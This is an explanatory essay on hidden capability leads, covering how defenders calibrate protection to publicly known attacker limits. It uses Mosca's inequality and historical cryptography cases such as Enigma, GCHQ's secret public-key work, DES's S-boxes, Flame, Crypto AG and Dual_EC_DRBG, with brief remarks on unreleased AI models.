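# Hidden capability leads: what an actor gains when defenders plan around publicly known limits

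## What a hidden margin is and why defenders depend on public limits

A hidden capability lead is an advantage an actor has because it can do more than outsiders know. The idea comes mainly from cryptography and computer security, where defenders must decide how much protection they need without knowing what attackers can do. It now applies to artificial intelligence too, because companies often use new AI models internally for months before releasing them. Banks, software makers, militaries and regulators all base this decision largely on public evidence: published attacks, break-ins that investigators uncover, and AI models' test scores.

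The *public frontier* is the most that any actor or AI model is publicly known to be able to do in a field at a given time. The *hidden margin* is the gap between an actor's real ability and that frontier, measured in time, cost or task difficulty. *Calibration* is a defender's choice of how much protection to put in place, based on an estimate of what attackers can do.

An old conference story shows how a hidden margin can be measured in years. In 1993 the cryptographer Mike Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the best-known cipher in commercial use, in about three and a half hours. According to Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, someone then offered him a similar machine that was five years old, at 85% of the cost. Lenstra and Verheul tell the story as entertainment, and it is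 hearsay. If it is true, someone had a hidden margin of at least five years over the published state of the art.

Roughly three kinds of actors hold such margins: AI developers, states and criminals. AI developers have them when they keep models inside the company that are well ahead of anything the public can use, as *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports an example in which unreleased models from the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. States have them through their militaries and intelligence agencies, which do their codebreaking in secret. Criminals have smaller margins, usually because they know of a way into a product and its maker does not.

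### Encryption, exploits and evaluations

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. If the cipher is well designed, the best attack is to try keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. DES had 56-bit keys, so an attacker would have to try about 2^55 of them on average to find the right one.

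Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read, which lets two computers with no prior contact set up a secure connection. The encryption relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse. In RSA, the classic scheme, the owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, and anyone who can recover the primes from the product can work out the private key. Nobody has proved that recovering them is hard. It is considered hard because the best published method would take far too long on the computers that people are known to have. The strength of an RSA key therefore depends partly on what people know, and a discovery can suddenly weaken the key even though the key itself has not changed. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum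 computer (a machine that calculates with quantum states, called qubits) recover the primes quickly. The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key family. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough yet. Encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand one that is are called post-quantum cryptography.

Software fails differently, because some programming mistakes let an outsider do things that the program's owner never allowed, such as reading other people's files. An *exploit* is a working method of using such a flaw. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a fix, which users then have to install. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not know about and for which no fix exists. A company that installs fixes once a month is making an assumption about how fast attackers can find flaws and turn them into exploits.

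An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws planted in a program, with fixed tools and time, and count how many it completes. The result shows that the model can do at least that much. Evaluators can test only the models they are given access to, and a result becomes part of the public frontier only if someone publishes it.

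### Secret weapons, bluffs and visible leads

Military scholars use the closely related concept of "clandestine capabilities", which the Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between revealing such an asset for political advantage and concealing it to keep it useful in war. Rivals may find a countermeasure if the state reveals the asset, but according to the paper's abstract, they stay unimpressed by a balance of power they cannot see.

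An actor has a hidden margin only in the capability it conceals. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successful American moves in the late Cold War. The engineering stayed secret, but air-defence planners now knew that aircraft which radar struggles to detect were real, and could spend money accordingly. Any performance they still underestimated remained a hidden margin, though a smaller one.

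Defenders who believe a bluff buy too much protection, rather than too little as they do against a hidden margin. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses states that reveal just enough about a weapon to make competitors spend on countermeasures against something they only half understand. The outward signs also differ, because a bluff works only if rivals notice it. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes China and Russia selectively disclosing advanced capabilities to make rivals revise their assessments, which the holder of a hidden margin hopes to prevent.

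A single zero-day is also a weak example of a hidden margin. Sensible defenders already assume that their software contains some undisclosed flaws, so one more hardly changes their plans, and one fix ends the advantage. The ability to find such flaws quickly and cheaply is a stronger example. Suppose defenders believe that a strong team finds one serious flaw a month in some product, but one actor can find one a day (the numbers are invented). Fixing any particular flaw sets that actor back by only a day. Meanwhile, the defenders are basing their patching schedule, their staffing and their estimate of how many intruders are already inside on the wrong rate.

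A hidden margin is different from a lead over competitors. A company whose released model tops every published test is ahead of its competitors, but those results don't give it a hidden margin, because anybody can plan around published scores. Two states may have the same secret attack, so that neither is ahead of the other, yet both have a hidden margin over every defender who relies on the public record.

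### Why defenders go by the public record

The plainest reason defenders plan around public limits is that they can't afford to defend everything against every attacker they might imagine. Stronger encryption, for example, requires new software, often new hardware, and a search through old systems to find where encryption is already used. Mascelli and Rodden (2025) note in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, that a new algorithm can take ten years or more to be fully built into information systems. One of the specialists in an article by AFCEA, a defence electronics association, cautioned against moving all data to post-quantum protection, since the move may be too expensive or cumbersome for some of it.

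The other reason defenders depend on public limits is that they can't measure a secret ability. A defender who allows for a hidden margin must still estimate its size, and there is about as little evidence for a margin of three years as for one of thirty.

Lenstra and Verheul's paper illustrates the difficulty well because they recognised it themselves. They ask, "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" and assume that unpublished work is many years ahead. They therefore start from a judgement that businesses could reasonably trust DES in 1982, rather than arguing that a key is safe because nobody has publicly broken one of that size. Breaking a DES key in software took about half a million "Mips Years" (a Mips Year is what one minicomputer of the late 1970s could do in a year), so they treat that much computing as out of reach for someone attacking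 commercial data in 1982. To update this threshold, they assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold per decade, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The threshold therefore rises two-hundredfold per decade, to 100 million Mips Years in 1992, 20 billion in 2002 and 4 trillion in 2012. A key is long enough if the best attack would need more computing than the threshold for as long as the data matters.

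But Lenstra and Verheul have to estimate from published research how much computing effort the best attack needs and how quickly attacks improve. For RSA, they assume that better mathematics halves the effort every 18 months, which matches the published record of the preceding 25 years. For elliptic curves, they assume no improvement by default, because the published record showed no substantial progress against well-chosen curves, though they also offer a setting for readers who doubt that this will last. They concede that nobody can say what has "already taken place surreptitiously", and then extrapolate from what researchers published between 1970 and 1999. It is hard to see what else they could have done. At most steps they lean towards caution by deliberately underestimating the effort an attack needs, which protects against any hidden margin smaller than the underestimate. Nobody can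 tell from the public record whether the real margin is that small.

### How the same method fails

Mistakes about attackers would do less harm if defenders made them independently. Some banks would overspend on security and others would underspend, and the first break-ins at the underprotected banks would alert the rest. But Lenstra observes in *Key Lengths* that standards, compatibility with older systems and vendors mostly determine which key lengths people use. Thousands of organisations therefore rely on the same estimate of what attackers can do, many without realising it. If a secret method exceeds that estimate, they all become vulnerable at once.

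Defenders also get no warning. An intruder who copies files from a server may leave traces there, but someone who has intercepted a message and can break its encryption reads it on his own machines, and the message's owner never sees anything unusual. Defenders would therefore know of no attacks whether or not someone was reading their messages, though they naturally take comfort in knowing of none.

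The public frontier can also stop moving because researchers stop publishing. For years they have published estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA with the usual 2,048-bit key. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a figure of one billion physical qubits for 2012 and 20 million for 2019. Mascelli and Rodden cite a 2025 estimate of under a million. A later estimate from a group in Sydney is below 100,000, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. Defenders could follow this ten-thousandfold drop in the estimates because every step was published. In December 2025, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that people who make these estimates will at some point stop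 publishing them, and that for all anyone knows this has already happened. He compared the situation to nuclear fission. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained fission in *Nature* in February 1939, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels. If something similar happens with codebreaking, defenders will keep planning around the last published figure while the true one continues to fall.

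### Collecting encrypted data now to read it later

An attacker who can't yet break an encryption scheme can copy encrypted traffic now and store it until they can. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". If the owner later switches to better encryption, that protects only what they send from then on, because they can't re-encrypt the copies the attacker already has.

Mascelli and Rodden use Bitcoin as their example because its data can be collected without interception. Anyone who runs a full node downloads a complete copy of the ledger. Even if the network adopted post-quantum cryptography tomorrow, the copies people already have would be no safer. Mascelli and Rodden also note that data owners may not see their data as stolen or even at risk, which makes sense because nothing is missing and nothing has leaked yet.

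Outsiders cannot easily establish how much encrypted data adversaries are collecting. The US standards institute, NIST, has said only that adversaries may benefit from capturing and keeping such data, according to a one-page brief from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) went further in a December 2026 release, saying that adversaries "are already collecting" it, as quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). The public cannot check this claim, but the NSA intercepts foreign communications for the US government, so it is in a good position to recognise the practice.

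### Mosca's inequality, with and without a hidden margin

Collection makes the lifetime of a secret matter. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time have to change their encryption sooner than others. The rule that bears his name turns this into arithmetic. Let *x* be the number of years for which the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the present encryption. Data is exposed if

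*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year *y*, just before the replacement is finished, and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the old encryption is broken before then, anyone who kept a copy can read the message while it still matters. In Mascelli and Rodden's example, an attacker copies data in 2025 that must stay secret for ten years. The owner switches to new encryption in 2027, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2030. The attacker can then read the 2025 data five years too early, even though the owner switched three years before the machine arrived.

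A defender with *x* = 5 and *y* = 4 looks safe against a public estimate of *z* = 10, because the sum is 9, which leaves a year to spare. But if some actor has a hidden margin of three years, it will be able to break the encryption in year 7. Mosca's rule has no term for a hidden margin, so this example subtracts it from *z* for illustration. The sum of 9 now exceeds 7, which means the defender has two years of exposure it doesn't know about.

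| Message sent in year | Must stay secret until year | Exposure if the break comes in year 10 | Exposure if the break comes in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | none |
| 1 | 6 | none | none |
| 2 | 7 | none | none |
| 3 | 8 | none | 1 year |
| 4 | 9 | none | 2 years |

A hidden margin of one year would not have harmed this defender, because the plan had a year of slack. Each year of margin beyond the slack adds a year of exposure. A defender who follows the public estimate closely to avoid wasting money therefore has the least protection if that estimate is wrong.

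In the real case, the slack may already be gone. *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) relates that in April 2026 Aaronson reported that experts he trusts expect a quantum computer able to break deployed encryption to be possible by around 2029. This is the opinion of some specialists, and in a 2024 survey that Mascelli and Rodden cite, only one expert in three expected such a machine before 2032. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government has moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. If the 2029 date is right, an agency that finishes exactly on the new deadline will be a year late even for secrets it needs to keep for only a day. For some equipment, *y* has no useful value, because some of what organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later, as the NSA warns in DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA urges faster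 shift to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Discovering the margin halfway through gives the defender only partial protection. Suppose the defender in the example learns the truth at the end of year 3 and, unrealistically, replaces all its encryption that night. This protects the messages it sends in year 4. But someone has already archived the messages it sent during year 3, and those will become readable in year 7, while they still matter.

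## Codebreaking leads that governments kept secret

Governments and companies have released dates for some of their old codebreaking secrets, which makes it possible to check how large their hidden leads were. In several cases the secrecy lasted much longer than the lead. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept one discovery secret for more than twenty years, although outsiders had caught up after about four.

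### Enigma after the war

German forces used the Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War. Polish codebreakers learned to read its messages before the war and shared what they knew with Britain and France in 1939. The British, and later the Americans, read them with the "bombe", a large electromechanical device that could find the machine's setting from a correct guess at part of a message's wording. Strict rules governed how commanders could act on the decrypts, and the codebreaking stayed secret for almost thirty years after the war.

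Around 1960, British officials were still telling historians the Enigma secret before letting them work on Winston Churchill's papers, according to Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025). The officials had reason to be nervous, because in 1958 GCHQ had to tell the Cabinet Office that one of its own historians had unknowingly sent Enigma material to his American counterpart.

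The public first noticed the secret in 1974, the date usually given for its end, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. The French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand had already told the story in a 1973 book that sold badly, and the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge disclosed it in his memoirs the same year, according to GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*. Winterbotham's book was poorly received inside the American agencies. In *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a review that stayed secret until 1996, Tordella asked whether a professional would rather such a revelation came from a man who knew "absolutely nothing of any technical aspects of the subject" or from one who knew a little.

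Keeping the secret after 1945 could only produce intelligence if somebody still trusted the machine. East Germany did. NSA's *The Last Days of the Enigma*, a declassified article by the agency's historian William Kvetkas, describes East German use that shrank until, by the early 1950s, only Berlin was left. The last network whose Enigma traffic the Americans read belonged to the Berlin police. It carried fire damage reports, the readiness of fire stations and minor arrests, and the people working on it couldn't understand why it had such a high priority. Kvetkas thinks the reason was the Berlin Tunnel, which the Americans and British were digging in order to tap cables in the east: police and fire reports might show whether the East Germans had noticed it. The East Germans stopped using Enigma in 1955, and the Americans ran their bombe for the last time in 1956. (A British traitor, George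 Blake, had probably given the tunnel away already.)

A more dramatic version of the story has Britain collecting captured Enigmas and selling them to newly independent countries, whose messages it could then read. David Kahn, the best-known historian of codebreaking, put this forward in a review of Winterbotham's book in December 1974. He introduced it with "It seems", and reasoned that if Britain could read Enigma in 1940 it could presumably do so in 1950. Later writers dropped the hedge. When the Enigma expert Mark Baldwin asked a group of specialists for evidence, they could name only thirty machines that ended up in Israel and one, now in an American collection, that came from Argentina, according to ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?*

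ScienceBlogs gives two other reasons to doubt the British sales. First, Enigmas now fetch very high prices, yet almost none has surfaced from Africa or the Middle East. That counts against large sales, though governments may have destroyed old cipher machines when they replaced them. Second, Churchill reportedly had the British codebreaking machines dismantled after the war, which would have left Britain unable to read its customers' messages. This reason is weak, because the Americans were still running a bombe in 1956. Post-war reliance on Enigma is well documented for East Germany, but the British sales remain unconfirmed, with no known buyer. No victim is documented for roughly the last eighteen years that the secret was kept.

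### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, everyone outside a few agencies believed that two people writing to each other in secret had to share a key beforehand. Armies and embassies therefore put great effort into delivering keys. James Ellis of GCHQ doubted that this was necessary. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis took his inspiration from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could put noise on the line so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The receiver thus helps hide the message without having agreed on a key with the sender.

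Ellis wrote two internal papers in 1970 showing that "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found something very close to the key-exchange method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford later discovered and published in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977.

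GCHQ remained silent about the discovery until December 1997, when it released Ellis's own account. Ellis had died less than a month earlier. A spokesman described the release as part of a "pan-governmental drive for openness", according to a New York Times report reposted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997).

This secret does not seem to have left anyone exposed. People who didn't know about GCHQ's new way to protect messages went on delivering keys by hand, which was expensive but no less safe than they thought. The case is more useful for showing how quickly a secret can lose its value. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency knew of the RSA technique, which "the cryptologic community" had discovered about five years before Rivest, and still considered it secret. The NSA had seen Rivest's application for a government research grant, but the wording was so general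 that nobody spotted the threat, and the agency sent the application back without comment.

### DES and the attack its designers kept quiet about

For about fifteen years, the public suspected the wrong part of the Data Encryption Standard. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, asked industry for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It eventually chose one from IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines. NBS published the whole algorithm and adopted it in 1977, but IBM did not publish its reasons for the design.

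Critics complained that the key was only 56 bits long and that nobody would explain the contents of the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers central to the cipher. At a workshop held by the National Bureau of Standards, mathematicians listed the tables' "non-random structure" among the cipher's potential weaknesses. When critics pressed IBM for its design criteria, the company replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the algorithm and had asked it not to discuss the matter, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). To many outsiders this sounded like a trapdoor, a hidden weakness through which the NSA could read everything.

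The S-boxes in DES were designed to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was then secret. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) explained how Coppersmith and the other IBM designers had defended against it.

DES encrypts a 64-bit block of text in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and then passes the result through lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear, so without them an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them. An attacker who follows a single message through the rounds soon can't work out the intermediate values, because each round mixes in more unknown key bits.

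Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once and looking only at the difference between them. Both messages meet the same key bits, so in the difference the key cancels out. With ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The S-boxes are the attacker's only obstacle. A given difference between two inputs to an S-box can produce several output differences, some more often than others. In Coppersmith's example, eight of the 32 input pairs with a particular difference produce the same output difference, so an attacker who guesses that outcome is right a quarter of the time. If a whole chain of such guesses is right from the first rounds to the last, the attacker learns something about the key. The attacker therefore needs enough pairs of messages for the whole chain to be right by chance.

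The designers set out to make that luck rare. One of their rules was that no output difference could turn up in more than eight of the 32 pairs, so that no single bet would be better than one in four. Other rules made a difference in one table spread to several tables in neighbouring rounds, which forces the attacker to place more bets. The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that disturbs three neighbouring tables in every second round, and the designers added a special rule to keep its odds low. The pattern gets through the three tables with probability

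7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about one in 234. An attacker who cuts corners in the first and last rounds must still get it through six times, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries. This agrees with the estimate by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who later published the attack, that breaking DES this way takes 2^47.2 messages.

The odds multiply, so small choices in the tables have large effects. If the pattern had got through with a chance of one in fifty (an invented figure), six passes would take about 16 billion messages, ten thousand times fewer. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any structural change they made to DES left it much weaker, so the structure that had looked suspicious in the 1970s was protecting the cipher.

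The tables worked even better than the attack's 160 trillion messages suggest, because the attacker has to choose the messages and then get the victim's machine, which holds the key, to encrypt all of them. Coppersmith puts the total at more than 10^15 bytes and reasonably calls this infeasible.

Trying every key needs no such cooperation, because the attacker does the work on his own machines. This was the real weakness, and the NSA contributed to it. According to the NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each eight-bit reduction cuts the work of trying every key by a factor of 256. In the history's account, some at the NSA feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. Others had just learned how much the Soviet Union was collecting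 from American telephone calls and wanted a cipher that worked. After agreeing to help, they debated whether a standard could resist every other attack but still be open to brute force on a massive and very expensive scale.

In 1978, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave a milder account. They reported that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and did not tamper with the design. Neither statement is exactly false, but readers at the time would not have guessed that the agency had asked for a 48-bit key.

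The problem with DES's short key was visible without secret knowledge. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, officials said that trying every key on their existing machines would take 17,000 years, but most of those present thought a special machine costing $10 to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Diffie and Hellman thought such a machine would cost $20 million. Wiener's million-dollar design followed in 1993, and in 1998 campaigners built a working machine. Whether the NSA had one earlier was secret, but outsiders could estimate what it would cost. Steven Levy (2001), in *Inkwell*, an online discussion of his book on the period, summed up the general view that DES had no back door and that its weakness, if it had one, was the short key that everybody could see.

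Many people were relying on DES by then, and it became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the American financial industry depended on it "almost entirely". Levy had the strong impression that the NSA had underestimated how far DES would spread and later regretted it, and he says government officials confirmed this.

Differential cryptanalysis mainly threatened ciphers whose designers did not know about it. The Japanese telephone company NTT produced FEAL, which its designers described as better than DES in several respects. Bert den Boer broke the first version in 1988 with between 100 and 10,000 encryptions. NTT doubled the number of rounds, and researchers broke that version too. Biham and Shamir went on to apply their method to versions of Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI and IBM's own earlier Lucifer, along with two hash functions.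 The designers of these ciphers had prepared for the attacks in the published literature. Lenstra and Verheul later relied on the same literature when they recommended key sizes. IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had protected DES against it, but because the method was kept secret, competing ciphers remained vulnerable.

Coppersmith says this was the intention, at least where other countries were concerned. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that works against many ciphers and weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed" in cryptography.

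The secret came out because other people found differential cryptanalysis. Den Boer's earlier attack on FEAL contained some of the ideas. Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. At that point, their attack beat brute force on versions of DES with up to fifteen of the full sixteen rounds. Shortly before their 1993 book went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the technique all along. He published his own paper in 1994.

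Accounts often credit both IBM and the NSA with knowing of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. IBM's date comes from Coppersmith, who was there, but the NSA's is an inference. In Levy's account, as summarised in an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, IBM researchers found the attack in 1974 and the NSA asked them to keep it quiet. The NSA evidently understood the attack's value by the time IBM withheld the DES design criteria, so it knew of the attack by 1977 at the latest. It may have known years before IBM did, but none of these accounts gives a date for when it learned.

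### Flame

In May 2012, researchers found advanced espionage malware, which they called Flame, on computers in the Middle East. It spread through a network by posing as a security update from Microsoft. Windows accepted the update because it carried what looked like a valid Microsoft signature.

The forgery depended on MD5, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so if somebody can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Researchers including Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI had shown in 2008 that they could forge the certificates that secure websites this way. Stevens at first assumed that Flame's makers had used his method, which he had made public in June 2009. When he examined the forged certificate with his own forensic tool, he found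 an unpublished variant. CWI described the work as "world-class" cryptanalysis.

Flame's makers were good mathematicians, but it's less clear that they were ahead of academic researchers. Stevens argued that since they could have copied his method and didn't, they had probably started on their own before it was available. He called it "not unreasonable to assume" that their variant was in development before June 2009, as quoted in eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*. His inference is sensible but not proof, since they might have had other reasons to avoid a published method. Even if he is right, academics were working on the same kind of attack at roughly the same time, and they published theirs three years before anyone found Flame.

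In this case, the publicly known limits on what attackers could do were about right. Defenders who followed the open literature already knew that attackers could forge MD5 signatures, but they had been slow to act on it, and much software still accepted such signatures.

Flame also differs from the earlier cases in how the secret came out. Someone who only reads intercepted messages gives the sender no warning, but a forger has to give the forgery to the victim. Flame's makers left theirs on many victims' machines, and it contained enough mathematical evidence that Fillinger and Stevens were still extracting details of the attack years later, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

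### Leads that agencies manufactured

In all the cases so far, somebody discovered something about a cipher before others did. An agency can also get a lead by making sure that the product is weak. The Swiss company Crypto AG was one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines, and governments bought from it partly because it was Swiss. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned it in equal shares through intermediaries from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 1994, according to the Crypto Museum, a Dutch site that advised journalists on the story. Only a few of the company's employees knew.

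The machines encrypted messages weakly. Their output looked random but wasn't, so the agencies could read what customers sent. According to the CIA's secret history of the operation, as reported by Gizmodo, it produced roughly 40% of American interceptions of foreign governments in the 1980s and 90% of West Germany's. DW reports that more than 120 countries bought the machines, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts the number at over sixty.

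The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, after the Post and ZDF had obtained the CIA history. As with Enigma, people remember the date when the proof came out, but the operation had not been completely secret for the fifty years before that. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) linked to a 1995 news story on the same subject and described it as "not new news".

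Dual_EC_DRBG was a weakened standard for generating random numbers, which security systems use to make keys. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. *Dual EC*, by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, explains why cryptographers distrusted the standard early on. The generator was slower and less random than the alternatives, and whoever designed it could have chosen its constants so as to predict all its output.

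NIST standardised the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG anyway, in June 2006. The Canadian company Certicom had noticed the possibility of a back door by 2005 and filed for patents on it, and the NSA also knew by then, if not earlier, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. One of the patent applications became public a month after the standard. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the problem at a major cryptography conference. That November, Schneier (2007) advised readers in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator "under any circumstances".

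NIST changed its position on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it had standardized, only in September 2013, after the New York Times reported that the NSA had put a back door in it. The report drew on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. NIST then "strongly" advised against using its own standard, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). By then, companies had built the generator into products. Researchers later traced a severe vulnerability in ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's firewalls, to the way it used Dual_EC_DRBG.

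The agencies had a hidden lead over customers of Crypto AG and users of Dual_EC_DRBG, who were less safe than they thought, but this lead is not evidence of superior mathematics. The CIA could read messages from Crypto AG's machines because it owned the company that made them. Longer keys or a more cautious estimate of attackers' abilities would not have helped much either, since defenders can't allow for a weakness in the product they rely on for security. A design open to inspection would have helped. Outsiders found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG at about the time it became a standard, because the specification was public. They could not inspect Crypto AG's sealed machines and had only rumours about them.

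### Were the agencies always decades ahead?

The dated cases do not show that intelligence agencies are decades ahead of everyone else and always will be, though people who hear about DES often conclude this. The table below leaves out Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG. It also leaves out Enigma, because governments had no real competition in codebreaking at that time. According to the NSA history, only governments had the resources for serious codebreaking then, and cryptography became an academic subject only after the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on information theory in 1948.

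| Discovery | Known in secret by | Published by others | Lead | Secret admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | about 1993 |
| Flame's MD5 attack | probably before June 2009 | June 2009 (a different variant) | unknown, perhaps very short | found in use, 2012 |

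Only one of these leads lasted at least a decade. The figures are minimums, since an agency may have known something before the earliest date on record. But the public-key leads could have lasted decades only if GCHQ had made the discovery long before Ellis wrote the paper proposing it.

Those who kept the differential attack secret may also have missed another attack. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui of Japan developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than the differential attack and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to the linear attack, and that as far as he could recall the designers hadn't used it. The natural reading is that IBM did not know the attack. *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015), a post to a cryptography mailing list, considers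 another possibility, that the NSA strengthened DES against the attack IBM knew about and left it open to one that only the NSA knew. The public record neither supports this nor rules it out. But the linear attack on DES was harder to carry out than trying every key, so it would have been odd for the NSA to leave DES open to it on purpose.

The NSA feared that its lead was shrinking as open research grew. In 1977 and 1978 its new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, looked for ways to control academic cryptography. His lawyers drafted a law that would have let a government board restrict the spread of sensitive work for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed, but it made no progress in Congress. These efforts suggest that the agency was not confident of staying decades ahead of the universities. One group at the NSA preferred to do nothing, arguing that any public discussion would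 make foreign governments aware of their cryptographic problems and lead them to buy better equipment. The group understood that much of the agency's advantage depended on what its targets didn't know.

Later events fit this fear. In the 1970s academics could only complain that they didn't understand the S-boxes. In 2007 they could point to the back door in a government standard, and in 2012 one of them recognised an unpublished attack from its traces because he had built a rival version. But the table alone is poor evidence that the leads declined steadily. The leads in public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis began within a few years of each other, though the differential cryptanalysis lead lasted at least four times as long as the RSA lead. The difference may have depended less on the period than on whether any academic happened to be working on the same problem.

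A more serious difficulty is that the table can include only leads that have ended. If an agency discovered an attack in 2005 and keeps it secret for 25 years, it won't appear until 2030. Any lead that began in 2005 and is known by December 2026 must have lasted less than 22 years, and any that began in 2016 less than 11. Recent leads would therefore look short even if agencies were as far ahead as ever, because the long ones would still be secret. A list of exposed secrets, however carefully dated, can't prove that the margin has narrowed, although this limitation isn't evidence that long recent leads exist.

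Agencies also choose some of what gets onto the list, and they have little reason to publicise discoveries that academics made first. GCHQ, by contrast, has told Ellis's story more than once. It published his two papers from 1970 to accompany a speech about back doors in encryption that its director, Robert Hannigan, gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, suspected that GCHQ wanted to reaffirm its credentials. This selection makes the agencies look further ahead than they were, the absence of long leads from the list has the opposite effect, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

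Asking insiders hasn't settled how large these secret leads were. *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Farquhar, 2008) recalls a conversation in the late 1990s with an Australian signals intelligence officer, who was asked what the English-speaking agencies had called differential cryptanalysis. The technique had been in print for years by then, but the officer thought about it and declined to answer. Biham and Shamir put a better question to Coppersmith, who was better placed to answer. They asked whether their attack on DES was the strongest his team had known of, and he wouldn't say.

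## Stockpiles and markets for unknown software flaws

Secret codebreaking methods are rare, so it is hard to say how long one typically stays secret. Unknown software flaws are much more common. Brokers advertise prices for them, and researchers have tried to measure how long they remain unknown.

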